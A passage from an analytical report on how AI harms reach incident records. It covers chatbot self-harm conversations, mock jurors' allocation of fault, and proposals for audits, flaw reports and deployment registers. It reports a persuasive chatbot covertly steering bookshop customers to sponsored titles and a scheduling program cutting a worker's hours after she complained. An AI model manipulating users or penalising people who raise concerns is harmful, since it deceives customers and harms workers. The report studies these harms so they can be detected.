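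News coverage also distorts trends. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in American users, or failed to discourage them. Matching entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

They then used company figures and surveys to estimate the true number of such conversations, at about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought this kind of support grew faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from roughly 60% to a third. The totals may be far too high, because the failure rates come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately challenging conversations and the researchers applied them to every chatbot. Still, the raw entries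 grew almost tenfold while the estimated harm less than doubled.

Incident reports could undercount harms in future. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI inflates the number of reported incidents, but that journalists may lose interest in individual cases as AI becomes routine. A harm that people have got used to would then drop out of the record even if it became more common.

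### What people describe when somebody asks

Shank and Gott (2020) asked people which moral wrongs they had personally seen an AI commit. They wrote six questions, one for each violation in Moral Foundations Theory. Some were about an AI that had seemed to act immorally, and others were about a person who had suffered. Respondents picked one question and answered it in their own words.

The most common answer, at 31%, was that an AI had exposed someone's personal information, for example to colleagues or relatives through a shared device. Another 20% described an AI exposing people, often children, to nudity, violence or swearing. Few of these incidents would have made the news, so the databases largely miss everyday incidents like these.

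It is less certain that the categories made the difference, because no comparison group was asked a single general question. Banks's interviews offer some indirect evidence that they did, since a quarter of her participants named no bad behaviour by chatbots until she asked about it directly. The percentages also partly reflect which question people preferred to answer. Shank and Gott treated privacy as part of liberty, which may have led people to tell stories about leaked information instead of control.

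Both common answers describe things people can see or hear. Respondents can't describe steering they never noticed or a job advert they never saw, whatever they are asked.

### Who gets the fault

An incident report can record a harm correctly without settling who is responsible for it. In the mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, some of the fault that people had assigned to the AI shifted to the victim or user once the researchers ruled out assigning fault to the AI.

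Jurors blamed the AI most often in the cases where the company that deployed it had helped to cause the harm. They gave it some fault in 39.6% of verdicts about a leaked manuscript and 37.1% of those about deleted business data. They did so in only 15.6% of verdicts about the fake kidnapping and 9.5% of those about a weight-loss plan, where the company had not helped to cause the harm. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because "it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". This is close to Véliz's fear that blaming the machine lets its makers escape blame.

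In 40 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, removing the AI noticeably increased the victim's share of fault, though only 13 of these increases were larger than proportional scaling would produce. Even a small increase can be expensive. Under the simplest rule, a victim who has lost $100,000 recovers $1,000 less for each percentage point of fault. Under a stricter American rule called contributory negligence, a victim with any fault recovers nothing.

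When a human employee causes harm through careless work, American courts generally add the employee's share of the fault to the employer's. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer liable for the combined 64%. Nguyen and colleagues discuss treating an AI the same way, which would leave the victim's share of the fault unchanged.

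They also suggest that a victim should be able to collect the whole award from any company or user who deployed or used the AI carelessly. That would help when the user has no money, but not when jurors have shifted fault to the victim, because the court would still deduct the victim's own share. In 2026, Colorado passed a law that divides fault for discrimination between the developers and deployers of an automated decision system and assigns no share to the system itself.

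### What could bring the missing harms in

Reporting forms could ask about each kind of harm by name. This should work best for subordination, because people usually know that something about their job has changed. A form could ask Rosa whether her hours or pay had fallen since she last raised a concern. She could answer yes without knowing about the program or deciding that anyone had done wrong, and an investigator could then follow up. Such questions will also produce false alarms, like those from people who saw bias in the search engine, so someone has to check the answers.

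Audits of outcomes are more promising for manipulation and exclusion because they don't need a victim who noticed. In the bookshop, a fifth of the books on display were sponsored, but people using the persuasive chatbot chose sponsored books 61% of the time. Anyone with the sales records and the list of sponsored titles could see the steering, whereas an authority that waited for complaints would have 11 reports per thousand customers. An auditor could also compare the hours of warehouse staff who had complained with those of staff who hadn't, although the two groups might differ in other ways.

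Access is difficult because the company holds both the sales records and the list. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that some harms are too private or too spread out for incident reports, and that measuring them takes surveys and data from the companies. OpenAI has published figures on conversations about suicide, but Google had published none for its chatbot Gemini as of May 2026. The EU's AI Office can now order companies to keep data and explain their systems, on its own initiative or after a complaint. This power covers systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, which would include many chatbots but probably not Rosa's scheduler.

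Audits for exclusion also require data on sex, race or disability, which companies are often reluctant to collect. The amended AI Act lets employers that use high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Under the Act, this permission does not oblige them to look for bias, and an employer that does look may find a problem it then has to deal with.

Outsiders could report flaws before anyone can identify a victim. A flaw report describes a fault that others can reproduce, such as a chatbot that recommends sponsored books in 60 out of 100 test conversations. Flaw reports suit exclusion and manipulation because a tester can compare many cases, while each user sees only their own. Wei and Heim cite several proposals for documenting incidents and flaws, but a reporting system also has to accept the reports. The OECD's category of hazards could include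 them, while the EU's definition of a serious incident requires that the harm has already happened. Outsiders also need access to the system. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but only the employer and the vendor can test the program that sets Rosa's hours.

Rosa would first have to know that such a program exists. A record of each deployment could name the system, the company that switched it on, the date and the decisions it makes, and the employer could give a copy to everyone the system affects. She could then see that her hours fell soon after she complained and that a program had set them. The EU's register of AI systems is a start, and according to Cooley, providers must register even a system they consider exempt from the high-risk rules because its task is narrow. But a worker can't learn from a list of products which one her employer uses.

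Such a record would help people complain to the right company, but it would do less to settle who is at fault, since Nguyen's jurors shifted blame even though they knew which company had deployed each AI.
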